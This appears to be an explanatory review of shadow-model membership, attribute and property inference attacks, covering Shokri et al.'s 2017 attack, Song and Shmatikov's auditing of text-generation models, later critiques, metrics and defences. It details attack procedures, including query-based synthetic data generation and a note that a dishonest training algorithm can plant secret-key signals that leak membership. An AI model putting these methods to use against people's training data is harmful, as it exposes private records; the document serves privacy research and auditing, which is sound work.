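# Song and Shmatikov's shadow-data approach to inferring properties of training data, and the attacks that followed

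## What is shadow data, and what can it tell an attacker about a training set?

Shadow data is data collected to resemble a machine-learning model's training data when the real data is unavailable. An attacker can train models on shadow data, study how they reveal information about their training data, and apply the findings to a model that someone else trained. Computer scientists developed the method in the late 2010s to show that a model can leak private information even if its owner never releases the training data. People can also use the method to check whether a company trained a model on their messages without permission.

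A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, called its training set, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A hospital might train a model on past patients' records, each with symptoms and an outcome, by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the outcomes well. The hospital may then publish the model, or let customers query it over the internet, while keeping the records on its own computers. The target model is the model whose training set the attacker wants to learn about.

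An attacker with black-box access can send the target model an input and see the output, which for a classifier is usually a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. An attacker with white-box access can also see the model's parameters and the values its inner layers compute, including the representation, which is the list of numbers an inner layer uses to describe an input. In *ML-DOCTOR*, a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) link black-box access to commercial prediction services, and white-box access to data breaches and models that ship inside mobile devices. They also note that most black-box attacks in the literature assume the attacker knows the target's architecture, which is somewhat more than strict black-box access provides.

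Attacks of this kind are possible because a model may behave differently on the data it was trained on. If training goes too far, the model overfits, which means it does much better on its training examples than on new ones from the same source. Memorisation, the related tendency to store details of single examples, is harder to identify. A language model that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100 is" may have stored the answer from its training text, or may have learned arithmetic. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use compression to separate memorisation from generalisation. They measure how many bits it takes to encode a text with the help of a reference model that captures the general patterns of the data, and how many fewer it takes when the trained model is also available. They call this saving unintended memorisation.

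### Making labelled examples out of similar data

Suppose the attacker has one patient's record, sends it to the hospital's model, and sees that the model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.97. This could mean that the record was in the training set, but it could equally mean that the case is easy to predict. To learn to tell the difference, the attacker needs many outputs for records already known to be members or non-members of a training set. The attacker can get any number of outputs from the hospital's model, but they don't come labelled as member or non-member.

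Shadow data lets an attacker learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. An attacker might have 2,000 patient records from other hospitals, in the same format as the target model's training data. The attacker shuffles them, sets 1,000 aside, and trains a shadow model on the other 1,000 to do the same job as the target. The attacker then runs all 2,000 records through the shadow model and labels each output "in" if the record was used in training and "out" if it wasn't. These labels are certain because the attacker trained the model. The shadow model might give the true outcome an average probability of 0.95 on the "in" records and 0.80 on the "out" records. The attacker trains an ordinary classifier, called the attack model, on these 2,000 examples to distinguish the two kinds of output. Given the target's output on a patient's record, the attack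 model then predicts "in" or "out". The MIT lecture notes *Data Privacy and Security* describe the same steps and add that an attacker can repeat them with a new split and another shadow model to get more examples.

The attack model is built without any data from the target's training set. Applying it to the target assumes that similar models, trained in the same way on similar records, behave in similar ways. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) stated this assumption in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and supported it by experiment. The random split between "in" and "out" records also matters. If the "in" records came from one year and the "out" records from another, the attack model could appear successful by telling the years apart rather than by detecting membership.

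Papers differ on how similar shadow data must be to the target's training data. Liu and colleagues define a shadow dataset as one from the same distribution as the training set, meaning the same population sampled in the same way. Song and Shmatikov wrote in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models* (2019) that their shadow models could learn from data with a different distribution, and in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) that the attacker's data need not come from the same dataset as the input under attack. Auxiliary data is any data the attacker holds and uses to build the attack. Shadow data is auxiliary data from the target's distribution, or one close to it, but not from the training set itself. Many recent papers call shadow models reference models.

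### Four things an attacker may want to know

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a given record was in the training set. Knowing this can be harmful by itself. In MIT's example, a model is trained only on patients with HIV, so anyone whose record was in the set has HIV. The attack on the hospital is a form of membership inference that needs shadow models, but there are simpler methods. An attacker can guess that a record was in the set whenever the target model's loss on it, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, falls below some threshold. An attacker who already has part of the real training set can learn from those known members and, as Liu and colleagues point out, doesn't need a shadow model.

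User-level membership inference tests whether any of a person's data was in the training set. A person may have written hundreds of messages without knowing which ones a company used, so the attacker queries the target model with many of that person's texts and combines the outputs into one decision. Each labelled example is a person rather than a record, so each shadow model trains on the texts of some auxiliary users but not others.

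Attribute inference is an attempt to learn a sensitive fact about one record or input, such as the race of a person whose photograph has passed through a gender classifier. In the basic version, Song and Shmatikov trained no shadow model. Their attacker runs auxiliary photographs with known race through the target model's inner layers and trains an attack model to predict race from the resulting representations. Shadow models are unnecessary here because the attacker can label the photographs by race without knowing anything about the training set, whereas only the person who trained a model can label records by membership. Attribute inference may therefore reveal nothing about the training set, since the photograph under attack can be one that the model never trained on.

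Property inference, or distribution inference, is an attempt to learn about the training set as a whole. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) gives the example of a company's spam filter. Near the end of a financial quarter, an outsider who could infer from the filter what share of the company's emails had a negative tone might guess that business was going badly. The usual attack is shadow training on a larger scale. The attacker trains many models on data with one make-up and many on data with another (800 of each in Suri and Evans's experiments), then trains a meta-classifier, an attack model whose input describes a whole model rather than one output. Suri and Evans also tried a test that requires no training, which measures the target's accuracy on two datasets, one for each candidate make-up, and picks the one on which the target does better.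 They found that simple attacks often did as well as attacks that needed much more computation.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 200 works in *Inference Attacks*. They found that some authors classify attribute inference as "model inversion", others merge it with property inference, and at least one attack goes by both names in different papers. It is therefore safer to classify an attack by what the attacker wants to learn than by the paper's title.

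Any useful model reveals something about the population its training data came from, which complicates the question of what should count as a leak. If a medical model shows that a visible trait goes with a genetic disorder, everyone with that trait becomes easier to diagnose, including people whose records the hospital never had, so leaving one person out of the training set would protect nobody. Shokri and colleagues therefore count only what a model reveals about the people in its training set beyond what it reveals about anyone else from the same population. Membership inference fits this standard, but property inference fits it badly because the purpose of statistical learning is to capture facts about distributions. Suri and Evans concede that property inference is hard to tell apart from the model's ordinary purpose.

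Differential privacy, the main mathematical defence, follows the same dividing line. A training procedure $A$ satisfies it, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When both parameters are small, adding or removing one record hardly changes which model training produces, which limits the success of any membership attack. To cover user-level inference, the definition must compare datasets that differ in all of one person's data rather than in a single record. The limit doesn't apply to property inference, because a property such as the share of women in a large training set hardly changes when one person is added or removed. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, reports that several attempts to use differential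 privacy against property inference have failed.

### Whose approach it is

"Song and Shmatikov's approach" is shorthand for a line of work that began with the paper that introduced shadow training, by Reza Shokri, Marco Stronati, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov. It appeared in 2016, but most authors cite it by its 2017 publication date. Song and Shmatikov then wrote two papers by themselves, the audit of text models (2019) and the overlearning paper (2020). In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) credit the audit as the first work to train reference models (ten of them) for attacks on language models.

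The fourth paper in this family is *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), by Luca Melis, Song, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Shmatikov. It studies several parties who train one model together by exchanging updates to its parameters. The attacker uses the shared model to compute updates from auxiliary data with and without some property, and learns to recognise the property in other parties' updates. Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues had introduced property inference before any of these four papers, and they were already training models on datasets with different properties so that a meta-classifier could learn from them.

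### Measuring success

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population. The attacker has to say which it was, and random guessing is right half the time.

Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels every record that scores above some threshold a member of the training set. The true-positive rate is the share of members labeled correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members labeled as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than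 guessing and 1 is perfect.

An attack can have a respectable AUC and still be useless for finding members. For example, an attack might score half of all non-members below every member but be unable to tell the other half from members. A random member would then outscore the low-scoring non-members every time and the others half the time, for an AUC of 0.75. That AUC is above chance only because the attack can rule out some non-members. If the attacker may wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, the attack finds just two members in a thousand.

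Carlini and colleagues showed that average accuracy can be a misleading measure of a membership inference attack. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, held out another 25,000 as non-members, and used a simple loss threshold to guess which were which. The attack was right 60% of the time, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Even among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than chance. Average accuracy can also understate the risk. An attack that identifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an average accuracy of only 50.05%, yet it would be a serious breach for the people it identifies. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.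 In *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, Baidoo and Diboo (2026) found that AUC, an aggregate measure, was still the most common one in the four studies of language models they compared.

False positives matter more outside the laboratory because most records there are non-members. Rezaei and Liu raised this problem early, in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), when published results seldom mentioned false positives. For example, an attack might correctly flag 60% of members and wrongly flag 40% of non-members. In a test with equal numbers of each, 60% of the records it flags are members. If the same attack is run on the records of 100,000 patients, of whom 1,000 were in the training set, it flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only about one flagged record in 67 belongs to a member.

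## How does shadow training detect that a record was in the training set?

Shokri, Stronati, Song and Shmatikov turned membership inference into a classification problem. Their attacker has black-box access to the target model, holds a record and knows its true class. The attacker must also be able to train similar models, called shadow models, either by knowing the target's type and training algorithm or by using the same cloud service as the target's owner. Google and Amazon sold such services at the time. A customer uploaded data and received a model to query, but could not choose or see the model's type. The attack was still possible because an attacker could upload other data to the same service and get shadow models built in the same way.

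### The procedure

The attacker chooses a number of shadow models, $k$, and then follows these steps:

1. Train each shadow model on a random set of auxiliary records, and keep a separate set of the same size for testing.
2. Query the shadow model with both sets, label the outputs "in" or "out", and store each with the record's true class.
3. Pool the labelled outputs of all $k$ shadow models and sort them by true class.
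4. For each class, train a separate attack model to predict "in" or "out" from the list of probabilities.
5. Query the target model with the record under attack, and pass the output to the attack model for that record's class.

For a record with features $x$ and true class $y$, the attack model estimates

$$\Pr[(x,y) \in D \mid y, f(x)],$$

where $D$ is the target's training set and $f(x)$ is the target's list of probabilities.

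In one experiment, Shokri and colleagues trained 20 shadow models to sort shoppers into 100 shopping styles. They trained each model on 10,000 records and tested it on another 10,000, which gave them 400,000 labelled outputs, or about 4,000 per class. Any program that can learn to tell two categories apart can serve as the attack model. They mostly used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, but the attack also worked when Google's service trained both the attack model and its target.

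The attack needs a separate attack model for each class because the target model's probabilities depend heavily on a record's true class, whether or not the record is a member. The target might typically give the correct class a probability of 0.9 for a new record from a common, distinctive class, but only 0.5 for a new record from a rare class. A single attack model that ignored the class would tend to mistake new records from the common class for members.

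Shadow training assumes that similar models behave in similar ways. Rezaei and Liu split this into two assumptions, that the shadow models have the same structure as the target model and that their training data comes from the same distribution as the target's. Salem and colleagues relaxed both in *ML-Leaks*.

Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, tested how much the structure matters. They tried combinations of four simple model types (decision trees, logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes) as target, shadow and attack model on seven datasets. One target was a decision tree for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. With decision trees as shadow models, the attack was right about 90% of the time for every type of attack model. Logistic regression shadow models did about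 as well with three of the four attack model types, but with naive Bayes shadow models the attack's accuracy fell to between 61% and 67%.

On five of the seven datasets, the best result came from shadow models of a different type from the target, but using the target's type instead lowered the result by at most 0.16 percentage points on any dataset. An attacker who doesn't know the target's type can therefore often succeed, though a bad choice of shadow model can ruin the attack. Truex and colleagues argue that a shadow model has to show how adding one record to a training set shifts the boundaries a model draws between classes, which it can do without copying the target.

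### Three ways to make shadow data

An attacker who has real records from the same population as the training set can use them to train shadow models. Shokri and colleagues also tested attackers with less access to such data.

The most ambitious method uses the target model to find records for training the shadow models, on the theory that records it classifies with high confidence resemble the ones it was trained on. To make a record for a given class, the attacker uses a form of hill climbing, starting with random values for every feature and querying the target for the probability of that class. The attacker then repeatedly changes some randomly chosen features and queries the target again, keeping each change unless the probability falls. After discarding more than ten changes in a row, the attacker halves the number of features changed at once, which narrows the search.

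The search can end once the desired class is the target's top prediction and its probability passes a set minimum. The attacker then keeps the record with a probability equal to the target's confidence in that class, and otherwise continues the search. The purchase records have 600 yes-or-no features, one for each product. The search changed 128 of them at a time at first, and never fewer than four. The minimum confidence was 0.2, which is 20 times what an even spread over 100 classes would give. Each finished record took 156 queries on average. Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 records, so the attack needed about 4.7 million queries before training any shadow models.

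Hill climbing works only if the attacker can explore the possible inputs efficiently, and Shokri and colleagues warned that it may fail when the inputs are high-resolution images and the task is complex. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, each with 256 possible levels. Random changes to those values are very unlikely to turn noise into anything that resembles the target's training data.

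The second method uses only summary statistics about the population and doesn't query the target. If 12% of shoppers buy a product, the attacker gives each synthetic shopper that product with 12% probability, and does the same for all 600 products. Statisticians call this sampling each feature from its marginal distribution. Because the attacker draws each feature separately, the synthetic data loses any connection between products, such as nappies and baby food.

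The third method simulates an attacker whose data is real but inaccurate. Shokri and colleagues took records of places people had visited, again as yes-or-no features, and flipped a random 10% or 20% of the values before training the shadow models.

The table below gives the attack's results against models that Google's service trained. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, and recall is the true-positive rate.

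| Target's data | Shadow data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Purchases | Marginal distributions | 0.795 | 0.991 |
| Purchases | Hill climbing | 0.896 | 0.526 |
| Locations | Real records | 0.678 | 0.98 |
| Locations | Real records, 10% flipped | 0.666 | 0.99 |
| Locations | Real records, 20% flipped | 0.613 | 1.00 |

Shokri and colleagues reported 90% accuracy for the hill-climbing attack, which used fully synthetic shadow data and no prior knowledge of the training set. That figure is the precision, and the attack missed almost half of the members. Calculated from the table, overall accuracy on members and non-members was about 73% for hill climbing and 87% for marginal sampling.

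Hill climbing did worst on rare classes, with precision below 0.1 for a few of them. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6% of the target's training set, and some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. The target had too few examples to learn what such records look like, so its confidence didn't guide the search well.

Flipping 10% of the location features barely weakened the attack. At 20%, recall was perfect because the attack labeled too many records as members. Going by the figures, it wrongly flagged about 63% of non-members, up from 47% with clean data. Truex and colleagues also found, in tests with logistic regression, that noise in the shadow data lowered the attack's accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on purchases. Errors in the record under attack did more damage, so an attacker with limited time should focus on getting that record right.

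### Results on the models of 2017

The experiments covered seven datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs, in 10 and 100 classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The Adult dataset holds American census records, from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other three are closer to the private data people worry about, and contain shopping histories, the check-ins of Foursquare users in Bangkok, and hospital stays in Texas. Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models for each set of photographs, 60 for locations, 50 for digits, 20 each for purchases and census records, and 10 for hospital stays. These numbers were a compromise, since more shadow models make the attack more accurate but require more computation. They tested every attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives a precision of 0.5.

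Google's and Amazon's cloud services each trained a model on the same 10,000 purchase records. The attack's median precision over the 100 classes was 0.94 against Google's model and 0.74 against Amazon's with its default settings, and recall was close to 1 for both. Amazon's defaults allowed at most ten passes over the training data. With up to 100 passes and somewhat stronger regularisation, the median precision rose to 0.84.

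The possible harm was clearest with the Texas records, because everyone in the dataset had been in hospital. The attack was right more than 70% of the time on these records, well above guessing but not reliable enough to establish whether a particular person had been a patient.

The attack was most precise on CIFAR-100, with a median precision between 0.97 and 1 for training sets of 4,600 to 29,540 pictures. But even with the largest training set, the target model classified only 20% of new pictures correctly, compared with 60% for the CIFAR-10 model. Shokri and colleagues acknowledged that both models were heavily overfitted. It is easy to recognise the training data of a model that misclassifies most new pictures, and there would be little reason to use such a model.

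The attack failed on the models that generalised best. Its precision was 0.517 for handwritten digits and 0.503 for census records. The census model was almost equally accurate on its training data (84.8%) and on new data (84.2%), so there was little difference to detect. It also had only two classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so each output gave the attacker only one independent number.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) checked whether each of the seven targets had a gap between training and test accuracy of at most ten percentage points, and test accuracy within 5% of the best known result. Only the census model clearly met both conditions, and the attack on it did no better than guessing. Comparing models from 2017 with the best results known today is harsh, but the ten-point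 limit on overfitting is generous.

They also recalculated precision for a population in which members are scarce. If a share $p$ of the candidates are members, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. On CIFAR-100 the attack found 99% of members and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-members. Its precision is 97% when half of the candidates are members, but 78% when one in ten is.

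### Members, populations and overfitting

Shokri and colleagues argued that facts about a population don't count as leaks about members of the training set. Their example was model inversion, an attack that Fredrikson and colleagues had carried out on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes, so an attacker could work backwards from the dose to guess a genetic marker. The guesses were only about 4% more accurate for members than for non-members. In their own experiments, Shokri and colleagues drew members and non-members at random from the same population, so that knowledge of the population couldn't help to tell them apart.

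Overfitting explains much of the difference that remains. Shokri and colleagues grouped the same shoppers into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes by shopping style and had Google's service train a model for each version. All five models were almost perfect on their training data. As the number of classes rose from 2 to 100, accuracy on new data fell from 98% to 66%, while the attack's precision rose from 0.505 to 0.935. Shokri and colleagues suggested that a model with more classes has to extract more distinctive features from its data. Overfitting and the number of classes increased together, so this experiment alone can't show how much each contributed.

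Overfitting only partly explained the difference in leakage between cloud services. Google's purchase model leaked more than Amazon's default model, even though it was less overfitted, with a gap between training and test accuracy of 34 percentage points compared with Amazon's 47. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also matter.

Truex and colleagues found that the attack's success varied widely with the type of model. With 100 shopping styles, the attack had a precision of 92% against decision trees but only 55% against naive Bayes. A single shopper with unusual habits can add a new branch to a decision tree. Naive Bayes considers each feature separately and estimates its probabilities from many records, so one shopper barely changes them. Records that differed widely from others in their class were also generally easier to detect, because each had more influence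 on the model.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) formalized the link between overfitting and membership inference and tested the simple loss-threshold attack. The threshold was the target model's average training loss, which developers often publish. Both this attack and shadow training found more than 99% of members. Shadow training, which takes much more computation, was only slightly more precise on MNIST (0.517 against 0.505) and CIFAR-10 (0.72 to 0.74 against 0.694). It was much more precise on CIFAR-100 (more than 0.99 against 0.874).

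The same paper proved that a model can leak membership without overfitting if whoever supplies the training algorithm is dishonest. The algorithm can use a secret key to plant signals in the model's behaviour, which an accomplice with the key can later read. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy stayed below two percentage points, yet the accomplice could find at least 99% of members with a precision of at least 0.9. Even among honestly trained CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps, Carlini and colleagues found one that was 100 times as vulnerable as another to their own, stronger attack. Among the many models they trained, the more accurate ones also tended to be more vulnerable.

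### Attempts to stop the leak

Shokri and colleagues tried several defences on neural networks that they had trained on the purchase and hospital data. The simplest ones change only what the model reports. The owner can list only the most likely classes, round the probabilities, or make them more even. For the last of these, the owner divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ by a number $t$, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

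$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}.$$

A higher temperature makes the model appear less certain without changing its top prediction.

These measures had limited success. Without any defence, the attack on the purchase model was right 92% of the time. Listing only the top three classes, or rounding probabilities to three decimal places, made no difference, and a temperature of 20 reduced the attack's accuracy to 84%. Even when the model reported only its top class, with no probabilities, the attack was right 66% of the time. An overfitted model usually classifies its training records correctly and often misclassifies new ones, so a correct answer is evidence that the record was in the training set.

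Changing the training worked better. Shokri and colleagues used L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$ to the loss, where the $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters. The penalty discourages large parameters and so limits how closely the model can fit individual records. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the attack's accuracy on the purchase model fell to 77%, while the model's accuracy on new data rose from 66% to 72%. A penalty ten times as large reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but the model's accuracy dropped to 63%.

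Regularisation didn't make the hospital model safe. At the setting that gave the best accuracy on new patients, the attack still found 86% of members, and 69% of the records it flagged were members. Jebreel and colleagues calculate that it would wrongly flag 39% of non-members.

Shokri and colleagues also discussed differential privacy but didn't test it, and they warned that strong privacy settings may make a model much less accurate. They argued that companies such as Google and Amazon should take leakage into account when their services choose a model for a customer, and should warn customers about the risk.

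### The same attack on later models

All of these results come from small models from 2017 or earlier, and later researchers found the attack to be weaker. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) reports a new run of the attack on Purchase-100X, another version of the shopping data. About 67% of the records the attack flagged were members. Choosing the attack model's threshold to maximise precision, instead of leaving it at 0.5, raised this to 73%.

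Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on image classifiers that generalised much better, with test accuracies of about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. They used 256 shadow models and let the shadow data overlap with the target's training set, which gave the attacker a slight advantage over the original design. The attack was right 59.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on CIFAR-100. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found only 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, and at 0.001% it found none. They recommended that researchers stop using the purchase and Texas datasets, which they considered too simple to support general conclusions about privacy.

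The attack does poorly at low false-positive rates partly because it compares a record only with others of its class, so it tends to flag records that any competent model would classify easily. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) calls the method "Attack S" and finds that it adjusts for the label but not for the particular record or target model. Later likelihood-ratio attacks used shadow models to adjust for each record.

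Shadow models are still widely used, but the main complaint about them is now the amount of computation they require. According to *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025), an effective attack typically needs many shadow models, which makes it less practical against large models. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the leading methods train hundreds of shadow models without using any information from the target model. It instead trains a small number of models to imitate the target's behaviour closely, and reports better results with less than 5% of the computation.

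## How did Song and Shmatikov check whether a person's words trained a text model?

The 2017 attack requires a list of probabilities from the target model, and it works best when the target is badly overfitted. People who suspect that a company trained a phone keyboard or a chatbot on their messages may not be able to get those probabilities, and the model may not be badly overfitted. Song and Shmatikov (2018) designed a version of shadow training for this situation in *The Natural Auditor*. They published a revision in 2019 as *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*.

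Song and Shmatikov wanted to help enforce data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to know how organisations process their data, but the right is hard to enforce if nobody can check what a model's owner did. One of their examples was DeepMind's unauthorised use of British hospital patients' records. They believed theirs was the first beneficial use of membership inference. They called the attacker an auditor, but an intruder could use the same procedure.

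The auditor gets much less from each query than the 2017 attacker did. The target ranks words by likelihood without giving probabilities, and it may show only the first few words and accept only a handful of queries. It generalises well, so its accuracy is about the same on training text and new text. But the auditor only has to decide whether the training set included a particular person's writing, and most people have written many texts that can serve as evidence. Song and Shmatikov assumed that the auditor knows how the owner trained the target. The settings may be confidential, but other researchers had shown how to infer them from a finished model.

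### From a person's texts to a histogram

A text-generation model produces text one word at a time. At each position, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the word with the highest probability has rank 1. An auditor who has a person's text knows which word came next at each position and can look up that word's rank.

Song and Shmatikov give the example of a translation model and the sentence pair "I love you" and "Je t'aime". The French sentence has two words, so the model produces two ranked lists. If "Je" comes 2nd in the first list and "t'aime" comes 213th in the second, the auditor adds 2 and 213 to the person's set of ranks. The auditor does the same for the person's other texts, which can produce thousands of ranks.

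The next step is to summarise the ranks in a histogram. The auditor divides a vocabulary of $|V|$ words into $d$ bins of equal width $b = |V|/d$, and counts how many of the person's ranks $R$ fall into each bin:

$$h_i = |\{r \in R : (i-1)\,b \le r < i\,b\}|.$$

With a vocabulary of 5,000 words and 50 bins, each bin would cover 100 ranks, so "Je" would add one to the first bin and "t'aime" one to the third. The histogram has $d$ numbers no matter how much the person wrote, so one classifier can handle everyone. If the target returns only its top words, the auditor adds one more number, a count of how often the true word was missing from the list.

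The whole audit works as follows:

1. Take a reference dataset with texts by many people, and split the people at random into two halves.
2. Train a shadow model on the texts of one half, using the same procedure that produced the target.
3. Query the shadow model with the texts of everyone in the dataset, and turn each person's ranks into a histogram. Label it "member" if the person was in the training half and "non-member" otherwise.
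4. Repeat these steps with new splits and new shadow models.
5. Train a classifier on all the labelled histograms.
6. Query the target with the texts of the person in question, and give the resulting histogram to the classifier.

Song and Shmatikov trained ten shadow models to audit a word predictor, and five each for a translation model and a dialogue model. They used twice as many people for shadow training as were in the target model's training set. For a word predictor trained on 100 people's text, this gives 200 histograms from each shadow model and 2,000 in total.

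Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight $w_i$ for each bin and a constant $c$, and flags a person as a member if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i h_i + c > 0.$$

Every word in the person's texts therefore adds the weight of the bin its rank falls into, and the verdict depends on the sum.

Weak evidence from single words becomes useful when added up over many words. Suppose training on a text raises the average weight of its words by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too little to notice in a single word. The total over $n$ independent words then shifts by $0.1\sqrt{n}$ of its own standard deviations, which is 1 for 100 words and 5 for 2,500. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring words aren't independent and some people write more predictably than others.

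### Reddit users, TED speakers and film characters

The word predictor learned from Reddit comments posted in November 2017 by users with 150 to 500 posts. The translation model learned from TED talks in English and French, and the dialogue model from film scripts, with each fictional character treated as a "user". In the 2018 version, the word predictor trained on 100 users and the other two models on 300 each. All three used small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary of it. Here the summary was 128 numbers, each network had one layer, and the vocabulary was limited to the 5,000 most common words.

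When the auditor could see the full ranked vocabulary and send any number of queries, the audit made no mistakes on 100 members and 100 non-members for Reddit, or on 300 of each for the talks and the films. These samples are too small to show that false accusations are very rare. An audit that wrongly flags 3% of non-members would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no errors on 100 of them, and so would an audit that wrongly flags 1% when tested on 300.

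The audit also worked with few queries if the auditor chose them well. For each of a person's texts, Song and Shmatikov added up how often its words occur in general, then queried the target model with the texts that had the lowest totals. These texts tend to contain rare words, though the sum also favours short texts. A single query chosen this way gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the task, and eight gave an almost perfect AUC. With randomly chosen texts, the audit did poorly with fewer than eight queries. With 32 queries, every measure was above 0.9 on all three datasets. Each query is a whole sequence of words and yields a rank for every word in it, so someone testing a real keyboard might have to make a separate request for each word.

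### Shorter lists and unfamiliar shadow data

Deployed services rarely show a ranking of 5,000 words, so Song and Shmatikov repeated the audit with target models that showed only their 1 to 1,000 top-ranked words.

They also tested whether the shadow data has to resemble the target's data. In this cross-domain test, they trained shadow models on Wikipedia articles to audit the Reddit model, on European Parliament proceedings to audit the TED model, and on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system to audit the film model. These collections did not identify users, so Song and Shmatikov divided each one at random into artificial users. These users had no personal style, so the classifier had to rely on how ranks differ between training text and other text. In the 2019 version, the shadow models were also a different type of recurrent network from the target.

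The table shows some of the results from the 2018 version. Guessing would give 0.5 in every column.

| Target | Words shown | Accuracy, same domain | Accuracy, cross-domain | AUC, same domain | AUC, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5 | 0.550 | 0.490 | 0.572 | 0.525 |
| Reddit | 100 | 0.725 | 0.585 | 0.788 | 0.714 |
| Reddit | 500 | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| TED talks | 1 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
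| TED talks | 50 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| Films | 5 | 0.575 | 0.552 | 0.642 | 0.643 |
| Films | 100 | 0.647 | 0.570 | 0.714 | 0.669 |
| Films | 500 | 0.935 | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.969 |

Song and Shmatikov described the loss from using other shadow data as negligible. This is true of the translation model, and of the film model when it shows 500 words or more, but the loss can be large for shorter lists. When the Reddit model showed 100 words, the audit based on Wikipedia flagged 95 of the 100 members but also about 78 of the 100 non-members.

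Much of the drop in performance came from a badly placed threshold. With 1,000 words shown, the AUC for Reddit was 0.999 with either kind of shadow data, so nearly every member scored above nearly every non-member. But the threshold the classifier had learned from Wikipedia was too strict for Reddit, so the classifier missed 18 of the 100 members. Knowing the membership of a few Reddit users would have been enough to correct the threshold, but an outside auditor doesn't have that information.

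The audit worked poorly when a model returned only a few likely words at each position, even with shadow data from the right source. With five words, the audits of the Reddit and film models were little better than guessing, and a phone keyboard typically suggests only about three. The audit worked much better on the translation model, where it was right 72% of the time even when the model gave only its top word at each position.

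Song and Shmatikov took this as a sign of how strongly translation models memorise their training text. A simpler difference, in how often each model ranked the true word first, may also have contributed. The translation model did so 58.7% of the time in its training text and 53.5% in new text, while the Reddit model did so only about 20% of the time in either. A single suggested word is therefore more informative for the translation model. The average talk in the dataset has about 117 sentences, enough to make a gap of five percentage points visible.

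Later work suggests that variety in the shadow data matters as well as similarity. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained one attack model on ten language models, each fine-tuned (trained further) on three smaller collections of text. The attack model uses the rank of the true word along with many other features, and it judges single texts rather than people. It had an AUC of 0.908 on seven other models of the same general type (transformers) and also worked on three types of network that it hadn't trained on. With the total number of examples fixed at 18,000, training on 30 combinations of model and dataset gave an AUC of 0.860 on new combinations, compared with 0.796 for training on one. The attacker needs far more access than Song and Shmatikov's auditor, including scores for the whole vocabulary from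 both the fine-tuned model and the original.

### Texts the model never trained on, and garbled texts

People seldom know which of their messages a company used to train a model. Song and Shmatikov simulated this by training the target on part of each person's texts and then auditing it with a mix of used and unused texts. As the share of unused texts rose from 10% to 50%, the audit missed more members of the TED and film datasets. At 50%, it found almost none of the TED speakers.

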